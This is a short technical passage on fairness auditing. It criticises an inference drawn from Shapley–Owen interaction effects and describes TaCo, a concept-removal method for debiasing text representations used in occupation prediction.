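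The Shapley–Owen effect of the pair {x2, x3} is 0 because x2 and x3 do not interact, but together they explain half of the variance. Ruess's conclusion that the decision is completely unbiased with respect to that pair therefore does not follow. An auditor who wants to know whether a combination of attributes influences decisions needs the lower or total index of the whole set. A lender who discriminates strongly on both gender and ethnicity could meet Ruess's suggested requirement that the two have nearly equal Shapley effects.

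Text inputs may have no column for the protected attribute. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, addresses this with TaCo, a method that uses the concept ranking from COCKATIEL. In a model that predicts occupations from online biographies, TaCo finds the concepts that contribute most to predicting a sensitive variable such as gender. It then removes them from the model's internal representation of the text, leaving a less biased representation for predicting occupation.
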